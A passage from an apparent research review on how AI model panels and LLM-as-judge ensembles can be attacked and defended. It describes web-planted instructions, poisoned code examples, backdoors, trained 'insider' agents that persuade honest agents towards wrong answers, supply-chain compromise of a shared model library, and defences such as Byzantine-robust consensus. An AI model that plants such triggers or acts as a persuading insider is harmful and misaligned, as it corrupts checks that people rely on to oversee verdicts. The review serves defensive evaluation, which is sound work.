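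A planted instruction works only on models that follow instructions they find in a page, so some models in the group may resist it better than others. A false fact can mislead even a model that works as intended, because the model is meant to answer from the sources it receives.

*CodePoisonRAG* (2026) applies the false-fact method to programming assistants that look up example code before writing their own. It targets ten classes of security weakness in Java and C code. In one example, a comment above planted code says the code protects against a common web attack, but the code lacks that protection. An assistant that relies on the comment may copy the flaw. If several assistants draw on the same collection of examples, they can all receive the same misleading comment.

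How far such a page spreads depends on how the panel's software runs searches. Suppose a search has a 30% chance of returning the planted page, a member that reads it repeats the false claim 60% of the time, and members otherwise make no mistakes. If one search supplies all five members, a majority repeats the claim with probability 0.3 × 0.68, or about 20%. If each member runs its own search and the results are independent, the probability is about 4%. Real searches are unlikely to be fully independent, since members that use the same search engine will often receive the same pages.

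The evidence from real products is thinner. The Stack reports that Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous writer of jailbreaks, claimed to have put instructions on the web and, months later, used an 11-word prompt to make Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max find them with its search tool and follow them. The model produced obscene song lyrics that it should have refused to write. Commenters said they had repeated the trick with other models.

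If the claim is accurate, one set of planted pages influenced models from more than one developer. But nobody ran a controlled test, and Pliny both planted the text and wrote the prompt that led the model to it. The case does not show how often an ordinary question would lead several assistants to the same planted page.

### Has anyone poisoned the training data of a released model?

Banerjee and Aarne state that a security researcher "successfully backdoored" DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, in 2025 by placing malicious text in public code repositories. The researcher is again Pliny. If this were true, it would be a real case of one person poisoning a major model from the outside.

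Their source, the blog post *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), offers much weaker evidence than the statement suggests. Pliny had published jailbreaks for more than 25 models on the code-sharing site GitHub. DeepSeek's R1 later dropped its safeguards when a prompt mentioned Pliny by name, even without access to the web. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek must have trained the model on the collection of jailbreaks.

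The post includes no search of the training data and no comparison with a model that had not seen the collection. The prompt also told R1 to ignore its restrictions, so it may have worked as an ordinary jailbreak. R1 could have learned who Pliny is from articles and social media posts. A simple check would have been to rerun the prompt with an invented name.

Even if DeepSeek did train on the collection, this would show only that the model learned from public jailbreak text, not that the text created a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne present a plausible guess about R1's training data as a confirmed attack.

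Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. This is only mildly reassuring, because Semgrep also stressed that there is no reliable way to find such backdoors. A direct test of whether one source can corrupt many models would be to publish documents containing a harmless, unique trigger, wait for several companies to train new models, and try the trigger on all of them.

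## What does an attacker gain by combining routes or controlling a member?

An attacker who has poisoned only a minority of a panel can still control its decision by winning the other votes needed another way. On a panel of seven that decides by majority vote, the attacker needs four votes. Suppose two members learned a backdoor from the same planted documents, and a crafted input fools two of the other five. Either route alone yields only two votes, but an input that contains both the backdoor's trigger and the crafted text yields four and produces a false consensus.

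The table shows how often the majority of seven models is wrong on a yes-or-no question when the attacker already holds some votes, through a backdoor or by controlling members outright. In the middle column, the remaining members make only ordinary mistakes, at the baseline panel's 11% rate. Real attacks work only some of the time, so in the last column a crafted input fools each remaining member 30% of the time. Both columns assume that the remaining members err independently.

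| Votes the attacker already holds | Majority wrong, ordinary mistakes | Majority wrong, crafted input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 13% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 26% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 47% |
| 3 | 37% | 76% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

An attacker who uses only the crafted input succeeds 13% of the time. An attacker who only controls two backdoored members succeeds 9.7% of the time, when at least two other members happen to be wrong. An attacker who combines the two methods succeeds 47% of the time.

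This gain depends on the members failing independently. If the crafted input fooled either all of them or none, the attack would succeed 30% of the time whether the attacker controlled three votes or none. Combining routes therefore helps most against a panel whose members fail independently, which is the kind designers try to build.

### Both effects have to fit in one input

Every member of the panel judges the same input, so the trigger and the crafted text have to work side by side. This limits the attacker in several ways:

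- **Interference.** The trigger may disrupt the crafted text, or the reverse. If adding the trigger halves the crafted text's success rate from 30% to 15%, the combined attack wins 16% of the time instead of 47%.
- **Overlap.** The two routes have to reach different members. If the crafted text fools two of the seven at random, there is only a 48% chance (10 in 21) that neither already carries the backdoor.
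- **A common answer.** On a yes-or-no question all wrong votes are the same. If the panel has to name an amount or a recipient, the crafted text must produce the same wrong answer as a backdoor that the attacker may have planted months earlier.

An attacker who knows which members have the backdoor can get around some of these limits by inserting the trigger first, then optimising the rest of the input against only the other members. In the weighted sum used to attack several surrogates, this means giving the backdoored members a weight of zero. Someone who has planted a web page won't know in advance which developers trained on it, but can find out by sending the trigger to each model.

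Forcing the panel to abstain is easier, because the wrong answers don't have to match. Suppose the question has many possible answers and four of the seven members must agree. If the backdoor makes two members give one wrong answer and the crafted text makes two others give a different one, the correct answer has only three votes and the panel abstains.

### What combined attacks have achieved in experiments

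The closest study of poisoning and crafted inputs together concerns single image classifiers. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, searched for an altered picture *x* and altered model parameters θ that minimise

ℓ(*x*; θ) + λ ℓ_f(*x*) + ν ℓ_s(θ).

Here ℓ measures how far the classifier is from giving the attacker's chosen answer, ℓ_f measures how much the picture has changed, and ℓ_s measures how much the classifier's behaviour on other pictures has changed. The weights λ and ν set how much the attacker cares about keeping each change small. The search alternates between improving the picture while holding the model fixed and retraining the model on its original data mixed with copies of the new picture. It usually converges in fewer than 20 rounds.

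On pictures of skin lesions, the classifier's confidence in the attacker's answer was about 0.25 with an altered picture alone, 0.4 with a poisoned model alone and above 0.8 with both. In all three cases, each kind of change was limited to a fifth of what a single-route attack would use.

Pang and colleagues explain this with geometry. A classifier divides the space of possible pictures into regions, one for each answer. Altering the picture moves it towards the region for the answer the attacker wants, while poisoning the model makes that region bulge towards the picture. The model's answer also changes for every other picture inside the bulge, which might give the attack away. If the picture moves part of the way, the bulge can be smaller, and in many dimensions its volume shrinks much faster than its height. In nine dimensions, a shallow bulge four fifths as high has a third of the volume.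 On traffic signs, changing the picture by 5% of what an input-only attack would need cut the poisoning's side effects by nearly half.

A defence against one route may also fail when an attacker combines it with another. Pang and colleagues retrained poisoned skin-lesion models to resist crafted inputs. An ordinary input attack then worked less than 40% of the time, but an attack that combined poisoning with crafted inputs still worked close to 80% of the time, even though its limit on changes to the picture was 30 times smaller.

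In these experiments both routes act on the same model, whereas in the seven-member example they act on different ones. The results suggest a further danger for panels, since poisoning too weak to turn a member by itself might still make that member easier to fool. But the attacker in this study supplies the victim's model, and so is in a much stronger position than one who can only plant documents on the web.

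Self-driving cars are a closer match to a panel. Many combine a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, on the assumption that an attacker can't deceive both at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021). Earlier attacks had worked on one sensor at a time. Stickers change an object's colour but not the shape that lidar measures, and nobody had shown that the lasers used to deceive lidar would also fool a camera's detection software. Combining stickers and lasers would cost more and require precise synchronisation.

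Cao and colleagues instead changed the object's shape, which affects both the camera and the lidar. They started with a 3D model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and simulated how each sensor would record it. They then adjusted its shape until the driving system no longer detected an obstacle.

Researchers tested three types of altered object, each in 100 recorded road scenes, on the software of two open-source driving systems. The objects went undetected more than 91% of the time. Those designed to evade one method of combining sensor data also evaded another about 75% of the time. A real lidar failed to detect a 3D-printed version in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature set-up both sensors missed it at 85–90% of the positions tested. In a driving simulator, the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

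The attackers knew exactly how the driving software worked, and they physically tested both sensors together only at miniature scale. Still, one object deceived both the camera and the lidar because both depend on its shape, even though these sensors differ far more than two language models do. An attacker facing a panel of different models would likewise look for something that every model relies on.

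Few researchers have tested such attacks. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only a handful examined the step where the car combines data from its sensors. Sixteen studies proposed combining sensors as a defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question. Khan and colleagues also tested a true two-route attack, though only in simulation, that uses an infrared laser and false lidar returns to create an obstacle that isn't there.

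For language models, the nearest equivalent is an attack on systems that look up documents before answering. A planted passage has to rank highly in the search and also mislead the model that reads it. *Joint-GCG* (2025) optimises the passage for both at once, and its method matched or beat two earlier ones in fewer steps. But the search tool and the model are successive parts of one system, so an attacker who fools both still gains only one vote.

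None of these four studies used two routes at once against a panel of different language models. There is evidence for each part separately, since the same training data can give different models a common backdoor and one text can fool several models. It is an inference that a trigger and a crafted text would work together in one input and lead four members to the same verdict. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by fine-tuning two of seven open models to have a backdoor, optimising a text against the other five, and counting the votes with the trigger alone, the text alone and both.

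### How many controlled members can a panel tolerate?

An attacker who controls a member needs neither a trigger nor a crafted input. The member can vote wrongly on every question, or vote correctly until a particular case arrives. Computer scientists call such a member Byzantine, after Lamport, Shostak and Pease's 1982 paper *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, which examined how many such members a group of machines can tolerate.

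What an attacker gains by controlling a machine depends on who counts the votes. Without a counter that all the machines trust, they must agree on a result by exchanging messages. A hostile machine can then send conflicting messages to the others, and a group of three can't guarantee agreement if even one member does this.

To see why, suppose machine S announces a value to A and B. S tells A "yes", but B reports that S said "no". A can't tell whether S told them different things or B is lying. A must accept "yes", because if B is the liar, A has to agree with the honest S. But if S is the liar and told B "no", then B must accept "no" by the same reasoning, and the two honest machines end up with different values.

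A fourth machine, C, solves the problem. A, B and C tell one another what S said, and each takes the majority of the three values. If S is honest, at most one of the three is a lie, so the majority is right. If S is hostile, then A, B and C are all honest and hold the same three values, so they reach the same result. The argument against three machines also works for three groups of *f* machines each. Agreement among *n* machines therefore tolerates *f* arbitrary faults only if

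*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

With a trusted counter, each member sends in one vote and everyone accepts the total, so a hostile member can't tell different stories. The honest members then only have to outnumber the hostile ones, which requires

*n* ≥ 2*f* + 1.

A panel of seven can thus tolerate three hostile members with a trusted counter, but only two without one. Machines that lack a trusted counter can also reach agreement with an honest majority if they sign their messages and every message arrives within a known time. B could not then invent a statement by S, and A and B would find out if S signed two different values.

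Both limits assume that the honest members agree on the right answer. Machines running the same deterministic program usually do, but language models make mistakes. If an attacker controls three of seven members, the group still satisfies the 2*f* + 1 rule, but one mistake among the other four gives the attacker a majority. This happens 37% of the time at the baseline error rate.

### When members read each other's answers

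When members vote separately, a hostile member has only its own vote. In some systems, members first exchange answers and arguments, often over several rounds, to try to correct one another's mistakes. A hostile member can then also change how the others vote.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of language models to agree on a number. Each honest agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent sent all the others a number and a short justification. A run ended when at least two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the honest agents then held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

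In experiments by Berdoz and colleagues, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded even with no hostile agents. The larger of the two Qwen3 models tested succeeded 67.4% of the time and the smaller one 15.8%, and groups of sixteen did worse than groups of four. Mentioning in the prompt that hostile agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding a single hostile agent to a group of eight honest ones made the success rate collapse. Most failed runs ended in a timeout, and the agents rarely settled on a corrupted value.

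The researchers instructed the hostile agents to prevent agreement, so the experiment didn't measure how well they could steer the group toward a particular answer. The results therefore don't establish that a hostile member can only block agreement. The experiment also tested only one hostile strategy, on one family of models, with 25 runs per setting.

Under the classical limit, nine machines can tolerate one or even two hostile members, so the limit doesn't explain the collapse. The hostile agents had to send the same message to everyone, so every honest agent saw the same list of numbers. If the honest agents had all followed a fixed rule, such as taking the middle number, they would have agreed after one round, though not always on a number that an honest agent had proposed. Instead they negotiated, which gave the hostile agent repeated chances to interfere.

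*Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller effect in a similar game with a stronger model, GPT-4o. Three honest agents had to gather at one position on a line within ten rounds. They succeeded 95% of the time when the fourth agent was neutral, 86% when it was prompted to obstruct them, and 83% when an algorithm trained to do so chose its positions. With 500 games per setting, the difference between the two attackers could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues call the results preliminary.

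*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same university, trained a hostile agent, called the insider, to steer the others towards a chosen wrong answer. Groups of four agents debated multiple-choice questions for three rounds. The three honest agents all ran on Qwen3.5-9B, and the insider ran on a smaller Qwen model. Only the honest agents' final votes counted, so the insider could affect the result only by persuading them.

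The honest majority was right 69.1% of the time without an attack and 25.6% of the time with the trained insider in the group. If the three honest agents had answered separately, an insider without a vote could not have changed the result.

Most of the insider's effect came from its training. An untrained model in its place reduced the honest agents' average accuracy only from 69% to 61%. To train the insider, Ju and colleagues first built a simulator of the honest agents from about 3,000 recorded debates, then rewarded the insider for moving the simulated agents towards the wrong answer. During a real debate, the insider drafted several messages and sent the one that the simulator predicted would be most persuasive. It learned to present plausible-looking derivations, assert the wrong answer confidently, and claim that the group had already agreed on it.

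The insider had the honest agents' instructions and records of their behavior, and its final round of training used about 3,000 more debates with the real agents. Its success also depended partly on the target. In a number game like Sun's, the same approach was the strongest attack on four of six other models but had no effect on Gemma-3-12B. Ju and colleagues did not test groups of different models. A message that persuades one model may fail on another, so the fall from 69% to 26% is not an estimate for a mixed panel.

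### Can honest members ignore a hostile one?

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, propose a protection for groups that discuss their answers, called Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC). Each agent works as follows:

1. It answers the question and scores its own answer.
2. It receives the other agents' answers and scores them itself, ignoring any confidence that the senders claim.
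3. It discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
4. It revises its answer using what remains, and the process repeats.

*F* is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that the designers expect any agent to have. An earlier method, CP-WBFT, relied on each agent's stated confidence, which a hostile agent can set to the maximum.

The hardest test had four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and three hostile ones, on competition mathematics problems. After six rounds of discussion, the majority of the honest agents was right 93.3% of the time with SAC, compared with 10% for the earlier method. But the four honest agents had all been right on every problem beforehand, so a plain vote on the seven first answers, with no discussion, would have been correct every time, by four to three.

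Discussion can be more useful when the honest agents are weaker. In a test on easier mathematics, with small Qwen models, one hostile agent and all the agents able to communicate, the weaker honest agents improved from 42% to 55% under SAC and the stronger ones from 68% to 72%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that SAC depends on the agents being able to recognise a good answer. They also acknowledge that they tested only one hostile behaviour, which was to replay a weak model's answers and claim full confidence in them.

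Ju and colleagues tested SAC against an insider trained to persuade. It raised the honest agents' accuracy only from 25% to 37%, while two other filters raised it to 32% and 46%. Each SAC agent uses its own judgement to decide which answers to discard, and a persuasive argument influences that judgement. In Ju and colleagues' number game, SAC reduced agreement from 46% to 25% even with no attacker present.

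Retraining the honest agents worked much better. Ju and colleagues collected the agents' replies to the insider's messages and trained the agents to prefer replies that kept the answer they had given without an attack. Accuracy under attack was then 69%, about the same as with no insider. The retrained agents also resisted another group's persuasion attack. But the researchers did not train a new insider against them, so it is unclear how long the protection would last against an attacker that adapts.

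Another option is to stop the members from influencing one another. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system called DecentLLMs, in which worker models answer the question separately. A second group of evaluator models scores every answer on five criteria, and the system picks the answer with the best combined score. It combines the scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores, which limits how far a few extreme scores can pull the result.

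The design assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest. A majority is enough because the agents sign their messages and the network delivers them within a fixed time. Jo and Park tested this limit on one question by adding hostile evaluators to eight honest ones. The hostile evaluators gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to the rest. The system chose a correct answer with six hostile evaluators but chose the bad one with seven, even though the honest evaluators still outnumbered them eight to seven.

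A likely reason is that the honest evaluators disagreed, while the hostile ones gave identical scores. Honest evaluators' totals for one correct answer ranged from 19 to 100 out of 100. Seven identical sets of scores can keep the geometric median at their own value unless the other eight all differ from them in nearly the same direction. The hostile workers' answers were also easy to spot, because the researchers had inserted advertisements and altered numbers at random. An attacker with more convincing wrong answers would probably have needed fewer hostile evaluators.

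DecentLLMs also has no leader. In some earlier designs, a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it, so a hostile leader can waste a round by proposing a bad answer. In Jo and Park's worst-case simulations, the time these designs took to reach a decision grew almost in proportion to the number of hostile agents, while DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds regardless of the number.

### Software that every member shares

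An attacker who controls the software that runs a panel can report a false result. They could also change the question before the models see it, or replace the models' replies.

In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program call models from many companies through one interface. Such a library makes it easier to build a mixed panel, since the developer can switch models without rewriting the program, but it also routes all the models' traffic through one place. Malicious code there could read every question and reply and use the access keys for each company's service.

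An attacker who got code into such a library would still need it to recognise the panel's questions and alter the replies convincingly to create a false consensus. Forcing an abstention would be simpler, because the code would only have to block or garble enough replies. Neither attack requires knowledge of how the models work, and tests of the models' own resistance would not reveal the problem.

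The protections against hostile members help only partly. Signatures can reveal that someone changed a reply after the member signed it, but they don't help if the member's own software calls the model through the compromised library, because the library changes the reply before the member signs it. Giving each member its own vote counter removes the single counter as a target, but the members then have to agree among themselves. That brings back the stricter 3*f* + 1 limit unless they can rely on signatures and timely delivery.

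The same vote counting applies to the software that members share. If four or more members of a seven-model panel send their traffic through one library, an attacker who controls that library controls the majority. If no library carries more than three members, an attacker who compromises one still needs at least one more vote, which could come from a crafted input, a backdoor or an honest mistake by another member.

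## Does mixing architectures protect a panel?

An operator who wants a panel's members to have different weaknesses can choose existing models with different designs or train the members together for that purpose. The first option is possible even with commercial models that customers can only query. Joint training requires control over every member, and most of the research on it concerns small image classifiers.

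Both approaches hinder an attacker who builds an input against one model, hoping it works on the rest. There is much weaker evidence that they hinder an attacker who targets the whole panel. Jointly trained classifiers lost much of their apparent resistance when researchers designed attacks specifically for them, and the best-known result for mixed language models comes from an attack that targets one model at a time.

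### Training members to have different weaknesses

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool but usually less accurate on normal inputs. Joint training was meant to avoid this trade-off by letting each member keep the fragile patterns that help its accuracy, as long as the other members don't rely on the same ones.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, proposed a method that works as follows:

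1. Train all the members normally, then pick two training pictures at random, say a cat and a dog.
2. Change the dog picture slightly until one member's internal values for it are as close as possible to its values for the cat. A person still sees a dog, but this member tends to see a cat.
3. Train every other member to label the altered picture "dog".
4. Do the same for each member in turn, and repeat with new pictures.

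For member *i*, the altered picture *z*ᵢ is the one that minimises

‖*h*ᵢ(*z*) − *h*ᵢ(*x*)‖², subject to ‖*z* − *x*ₛ‖ ≤ ε,

where *x* is the cat, *x*ₛ is the dog and *h*ᵢ gives the member's internal values at one layer. Every other member *j* then learns to reduce its loss *L*(*f*ⱼ(*z*ᵢ), *y*ₛ), where *y*ₛ is the label "dog".

In DVERGE, a member can learn to resist attacks that fool the other members by using robust features or by using fragile patterns that differ from theirs. Adversarial training instead trains each model on attacks against itself, which pushes it towards robust features. The two methods need about as much computing. Yang and colleagues reported that DVERGE nearly eliminated the transfer of attacks between members, with little loss of accuracy. They designed it mainly against attacks built on outside models, and suggested adding adversarial training to defend against attackers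 with full access.

Other methods work on the gradients directly. If the members' gradients point in different directions, as *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) explains, the same small change is less likely to fool them all. A method called TRS (transferability reduced smooth) adds two penalties to the ordinary training loss. In outline, training minimises

average loss + *a* × similarity of the members' gradients + *b* × size of the gradients,

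where *a* and *b* set the strength of the penalties. In Demontis's formula for how much damage transfers, ε × ‖*g*‖ × cos α, the similarity penalty reduces cos α and the size penalty reduces ‖*g*‖. The size penalty also helps to keep the loss smooth. Without that, two gradients at right angles on the original picture could line up again a short distance away.

An earlier method, GAL (gradient alignment loss), penalises similarity between the gradients but does not penalise their size. ADP (adaptive diversity promoting) trains the members to agree on the right answer but differ in how they rank the wrong ones.

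### What stronger attacks found

Yu, Gao and Xu, in *MORA* (2022), showed that standard attacks had overstated how well these ensembles resist an attacker with full access. They identified two reasons why such attacks fail:

- **Flat outputs.** The ensembles average their members' probabilities. When a member is very confident, a tiny change to the picture hardly affects its probability, so the gradient is close to zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. A somewhat larger change might still fool the member.
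- **Conflicting directions.** Joint training gives the members different gradients, and these partly cancel when an attacker adds them up.

Yu and colleagues' attack, also called MORA, works on the members' raw scores before they become probabilities. At every step, it gives more weight to members whose scores would most change the combined answer, and it stops attacking members that are already wrong.

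The table shows how many pictures the ensembles still classified correctly when an attack could change each colour value by at most 1% of its full range. The reported figures come from the original studies, except for TRS, which Yu and colleagues had to retrain. The last column shows the results when the ensembles used a majority vote instead of averaging.

| Method and members | No attack | Reported under attack | Under MORA | Under MORA, majority vote |
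|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 | 92.9% | 29.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| ADP, 8 | 93.5% | 20.2% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| GAL, 3 | 89.4% | 19.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| GAL, 8 | 92.5% | 56.3% | 27.4% | 20.2% |
| TRS, 3 | 70.0% | 19.7% | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| TRS, 8 | 73.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 10.7% |
| DVERGE, 3 | 92.0% | 47.4% | 25.3% | 22.9% |
| DVERGE, 8 | 91.7% | 59.6% | 55.6% | 46.1% |

ADP's protection almost disappeared, and GAL's fell by half or more. AutoAttack, a widely used collection of strong attacks, had overestimated the eight-member GAL ensemble's accuracy under attack by ten points, putting it at 37.5%. DVERGE held up well with eight members, and adding members clearly helped it. But when Yu and colleagues allowed changes twice as large, accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero for most of the ensembles they tested.

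Adding adversarial training helped DVERGE panels withstand larger changes. A panel of three members trained this way still got 42.7% of pictures right when the permitted change was three times as large as in the table. A panel of eight was slightly easier to fool, getting 39.4% right, although it was more accurate on normal pictures.

### Switching between models at random

A moving target defence uses several models without a vote. The system picks one at random for each query, so the attacker never knows which model will answer.

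*Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) tested this as a game. In each round, the attacker submitted a picture, received the gradient of the randomly chosen model and used it to improve the picture. The attacker won by getting a wrong answer within 20 rounds. The table shows the average number of rounds that successful attacks took. ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG11 are three image classifier designs.

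| Models in rotation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 alone | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-18 and VGG11 | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG11 | 4.6 | 9.7 |

Three adversarially trained designs lasted about 1.3 rounds longer than one, a difference barely larger than the margin of error. The type of training mattered far more than the number of designs.

Random switching could even be worse than using a single adversarially trained model. The attacker needed 6.8 rounds on average against a rotation of two adversarially trained models and one ordinary model, compared with 8.4 against one adversarially trained ResNet-18. The attacker has to fool only the model that answers, and the ordinary model was usually the first to fail.

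Ahmed and colleagues attribute the failure to shared loss gradients. They compared ResNet-18 and VGG11 during the attacks and found that cos α averaged between 0.84 and 0.96 for every type of training. By Demontis's formula, a small step against one model would have at least 84% of its possible effect on the other, so attacking one design also helped against the other. This evidence is thin, because each comparison used a single picture. They proposed training the models to have different gradients as a next step, but MORA's results for GAL and TRS suggest that this would not be enough.

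### Where joint training stands now

Researchers still use these methods, but increasingly as additions to adversarial training. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, observe that encouraging diversity can leave some members vulnerable to certain attacks, and the others may be too weak to correct their errors. They divide the attacked images that are hard for the whole ensemble among its members, so that each learns to handle different ones, and add a penalty for the worst member's errors. They report gains of up to 17% when they add this approach to existing methods.

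They also prove that, under certain assumptions, two combined networks make fewer errors than one on similar pictures with different labels. But the proof compares two networks with a single network of the same kind, so it does not show that adding a second network is a better use of computing power than using one larger network.

By 2025 the older methods had become standard components. *Two is Better than One* (2025) builds compact ensembles using ADP, GAL, DVERGE or a fourth method that relies on the most confident member. With ResNet-18, the choice of method changed each measure of accuracy by less than two percentage points. *Learning from Peers* (2025) lists newer variants, including one that makes the members' internal representations less alike.

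*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* describes recent methods that train ensemble members on attacks against various public models, and others that save time by training with faster but weaker attacks. Since MORA, neither kind of training is convincing unless someone tests the finished ensemble with an attack designed for it.

None of this carries over easily to a panel of language models from several companies. An operator can't retrain GPT or Claude against each other's weaknesses, so they have to rely on whatever differences already exist between the models.

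### Seven mixed judges compared with the best single judge

The main evidence for choosing different language models comes from Maloyan's experiments with panels of judges, published first in Maloyan and Namiot's *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) and again in Maloyan's 2026 thesis. The attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B alone and 19.3% of the time against seven mixed models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes panels as the strongest defence identified in this work. The satellite company Viasat has used the method to protect a system that ranks recommendations.

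But Gemma-3-4B was the easiest of the five judges to fool. An operator choosing a single judge would do better to pick Claude 3 Opus, the most resistant, or GPT-4, which the attack fooled 45.7% of the time. The table compares the panels with the weakest and the strongest judge.

| System | Attack success rate | Points below Gemma-3-4B | Points below Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 42.9% | 30.9 | – |
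| Panel of 3 | 39.4% | 34.4 | 3.5 |
| Panel of 5 | 26.8% | 47.0 | 16.1 |
| Panel of 7 | 19.3% | 54.5 | 23.6 |

Simply replacing Gemma with Claude, without any panel, would provide more than half of the improvement. Each figure has a margin of error of six or seven points, so a panel of three can't be distinguished from Claude alone, but the larger panels did better than Claude by more than chance would explain.

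The attack itself raises a further doubt. As Maloyan sets out the algorithm, it takes a single target model. It keeps a population of 50 candidate texts and improves them over 20 generations, scoring each one by

0.8 × success against the target + 0.2 × similarity to the original text.

The algorithm does not count a panel's votes. Attackers could replace the first term with the share of members that give the verdict they want, and the search would then favour texts that work on several members at once. This might reduce the panels' advantage, which Maloyan attributes to the fact that texts tuned for one judge work only partly on the others.

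The voting rule may also account for part of the improvement from five members to seven, if Maloyan and Namiot counted undecided cases as failed attacks. They required at least 60% agreement for a decision. Three votes out of five are exactly 60%, but four out of seven are only 57%, so the panel of seven needed five votes. If an attack fooled each member independently 42.9% of the time, it would win at least four of seven votes 35% of the time, but at least five only 13% of the time.

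The experiments also don't separate the effect of mixing models from that of adding more of them. Maloyan reports that panels from a single family improved much less in preliminary tests, but says that measuring the difference "requires a separate study". How much variety a panel needs is also unknown. Maloyan and Namiot describe the panels only as varied combinations of sizes and architectures. They give individual results for five judges, so a panel of seven must repeat some models or include others with no published rate.

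### Why a different name is not a different weakness

A model's name identifies its seller, but not necessarily its base model, teachers or training data. Even using different architectures may not protect a panel. Elmecker-Plakolm's digit classifiers had different architectures, but they became easier to defeat together after learning from one teacher.

"Different architecture" is also a loose description of most language models, since nearly all are transformers. Maloyan's open judges were two Gemma models from Google and a Llama model from Meta. Attacks built on one worked on another 50.5% to 62.6% of the time, even when the two came from different companies.

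Maloyan's other tests show that the judges differed more in how easily they were fooled than in which attacks fooled them. The tests compared the adaptive search with three simpler attacks: a direct instruction, an instruction after a string of rare words, and a misleading context. All four attacks succeeded least often against Claude and second least often against GPT-4. The adaptive search succeeded about equally often against the two Gemma models, at 72.3% and 73.8%, although one had nearly seven times as many parameters. A panel of such judges may look varied when its members differ mainly in how well they resist attacks.

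On Llama, unlike the other judges, the direct instruction worked slightly better than the adaptive search. The misleading context succeeded against Llama 48% of the time, compared with 67% or 68% for the Gemmas. But success rates alone can't show whether two judges fail on the same texts.

Studies outside language models also give mixed results. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), on software that detects network intrusions, cites work in which combining different types of model improved resistance. But it warns against assuming that an ensemble is robust, because different models can have similarly vulnerable decision boundaries. The choice of models and attacks can determine whether an ensemble helps or hurts.

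*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform about equally well on the same task. The paper tests whether inputs altered to fool one small decision tree also fool others in its set. Trees that disagreed more with the attacked tree on ordinary data tended to resist the attack better, so a defender could switch to one of them after an attack.

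This protection assumes that the attacker reuses an input built against one tree. According to the paper, an attacker could instead target several released trees at once, though this currently takes a lot of computing. The paper reports that switching can still work against such attacks, but decision trees are far simpler than language models.

To show that two members have different weaknesses, an operator has to attack each one and try the successful inputs on the other. Both directions need testing because an attack may transfer from a strong model to a weak one but not back, so a panel of seven has 42 transfer rates to measure. Even if all the rates are low, the operator has to attack the members together, because an input built against one member may not exploit a weakness that all of them share.

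### What a mixed panel costs

A panel of seven makes about seven times as many model calls as a single judge. The delay depends on the slowest member if the calls run at the same time, but the delays add up if they run one after another. An operator who hosts the models also needs enough memory for all of them.

Maloyan measures the trade-off by dividing the gain in robustness by the sum of the lost usefulness and the added overhead. For a seven-member panel, this is 0.55 / (0.02 + 0.08), or 5.5. But the 0.55 is the improvement over Gemma, and the 0.08 covers only the extra delay when the models are called in parallel. Using Claude as the baseline lowers the gain to about 0.24 and the ratio to 2.4, before counting the sevenfold increase in computing.

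Filters are a cheaper defence than a panel of models. Maloyan combined three filters, which looked for unusual text, suspicious instructions and signs of an attack. Together they reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to 42.1%, about the same as a panel of three. An operator could put the same filters in front of Claude, and the result might be about as secure as a larger panel.

Adding models for variety may also lower a panel's resistance if the new members are weaker. Under majority voting, an attacker who needs four votes out of seven can ignore the three strongest members. Suppose an operator adds two judges to Claude, and an attacker can fool each judge independently at its individual rate. The attacker wins a majority 48% of the time if the added judges are GPT-4 and Llama, and 70% if they are the two Gemma models, compared with 42.9% against Claude alone. The panel does better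 than these figures only if a text that fools one judge tends to fail on the others.

Differences between members can also help an attacker who wants the panel to abstain. Maloyan and Namiot analyse a Kaggle competition in which entrants wrote essays to make several language-model judges give widely different scores. A mixed panel may therefore give fewer false verdicts but send more cases to human reviewers.

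### How to test a mixed panel fairly

A fair test would compare a complete panel with the best single judge, for the same computing budget and against attacks designed for each. The main steps are:

1. **Fix the systems in advance.** Name every member, the voting rule and the treatment of abstentions. Choose the best single judge on separate data, so that a lucky result doesn't decide the comparison.
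2. **Attack the whole panel.** Score each candidate input by how many members give the attacker's chosen answer. As in MORA, concentrate on members that could still change the result, and allow the attack to ignore those it doesn't need.
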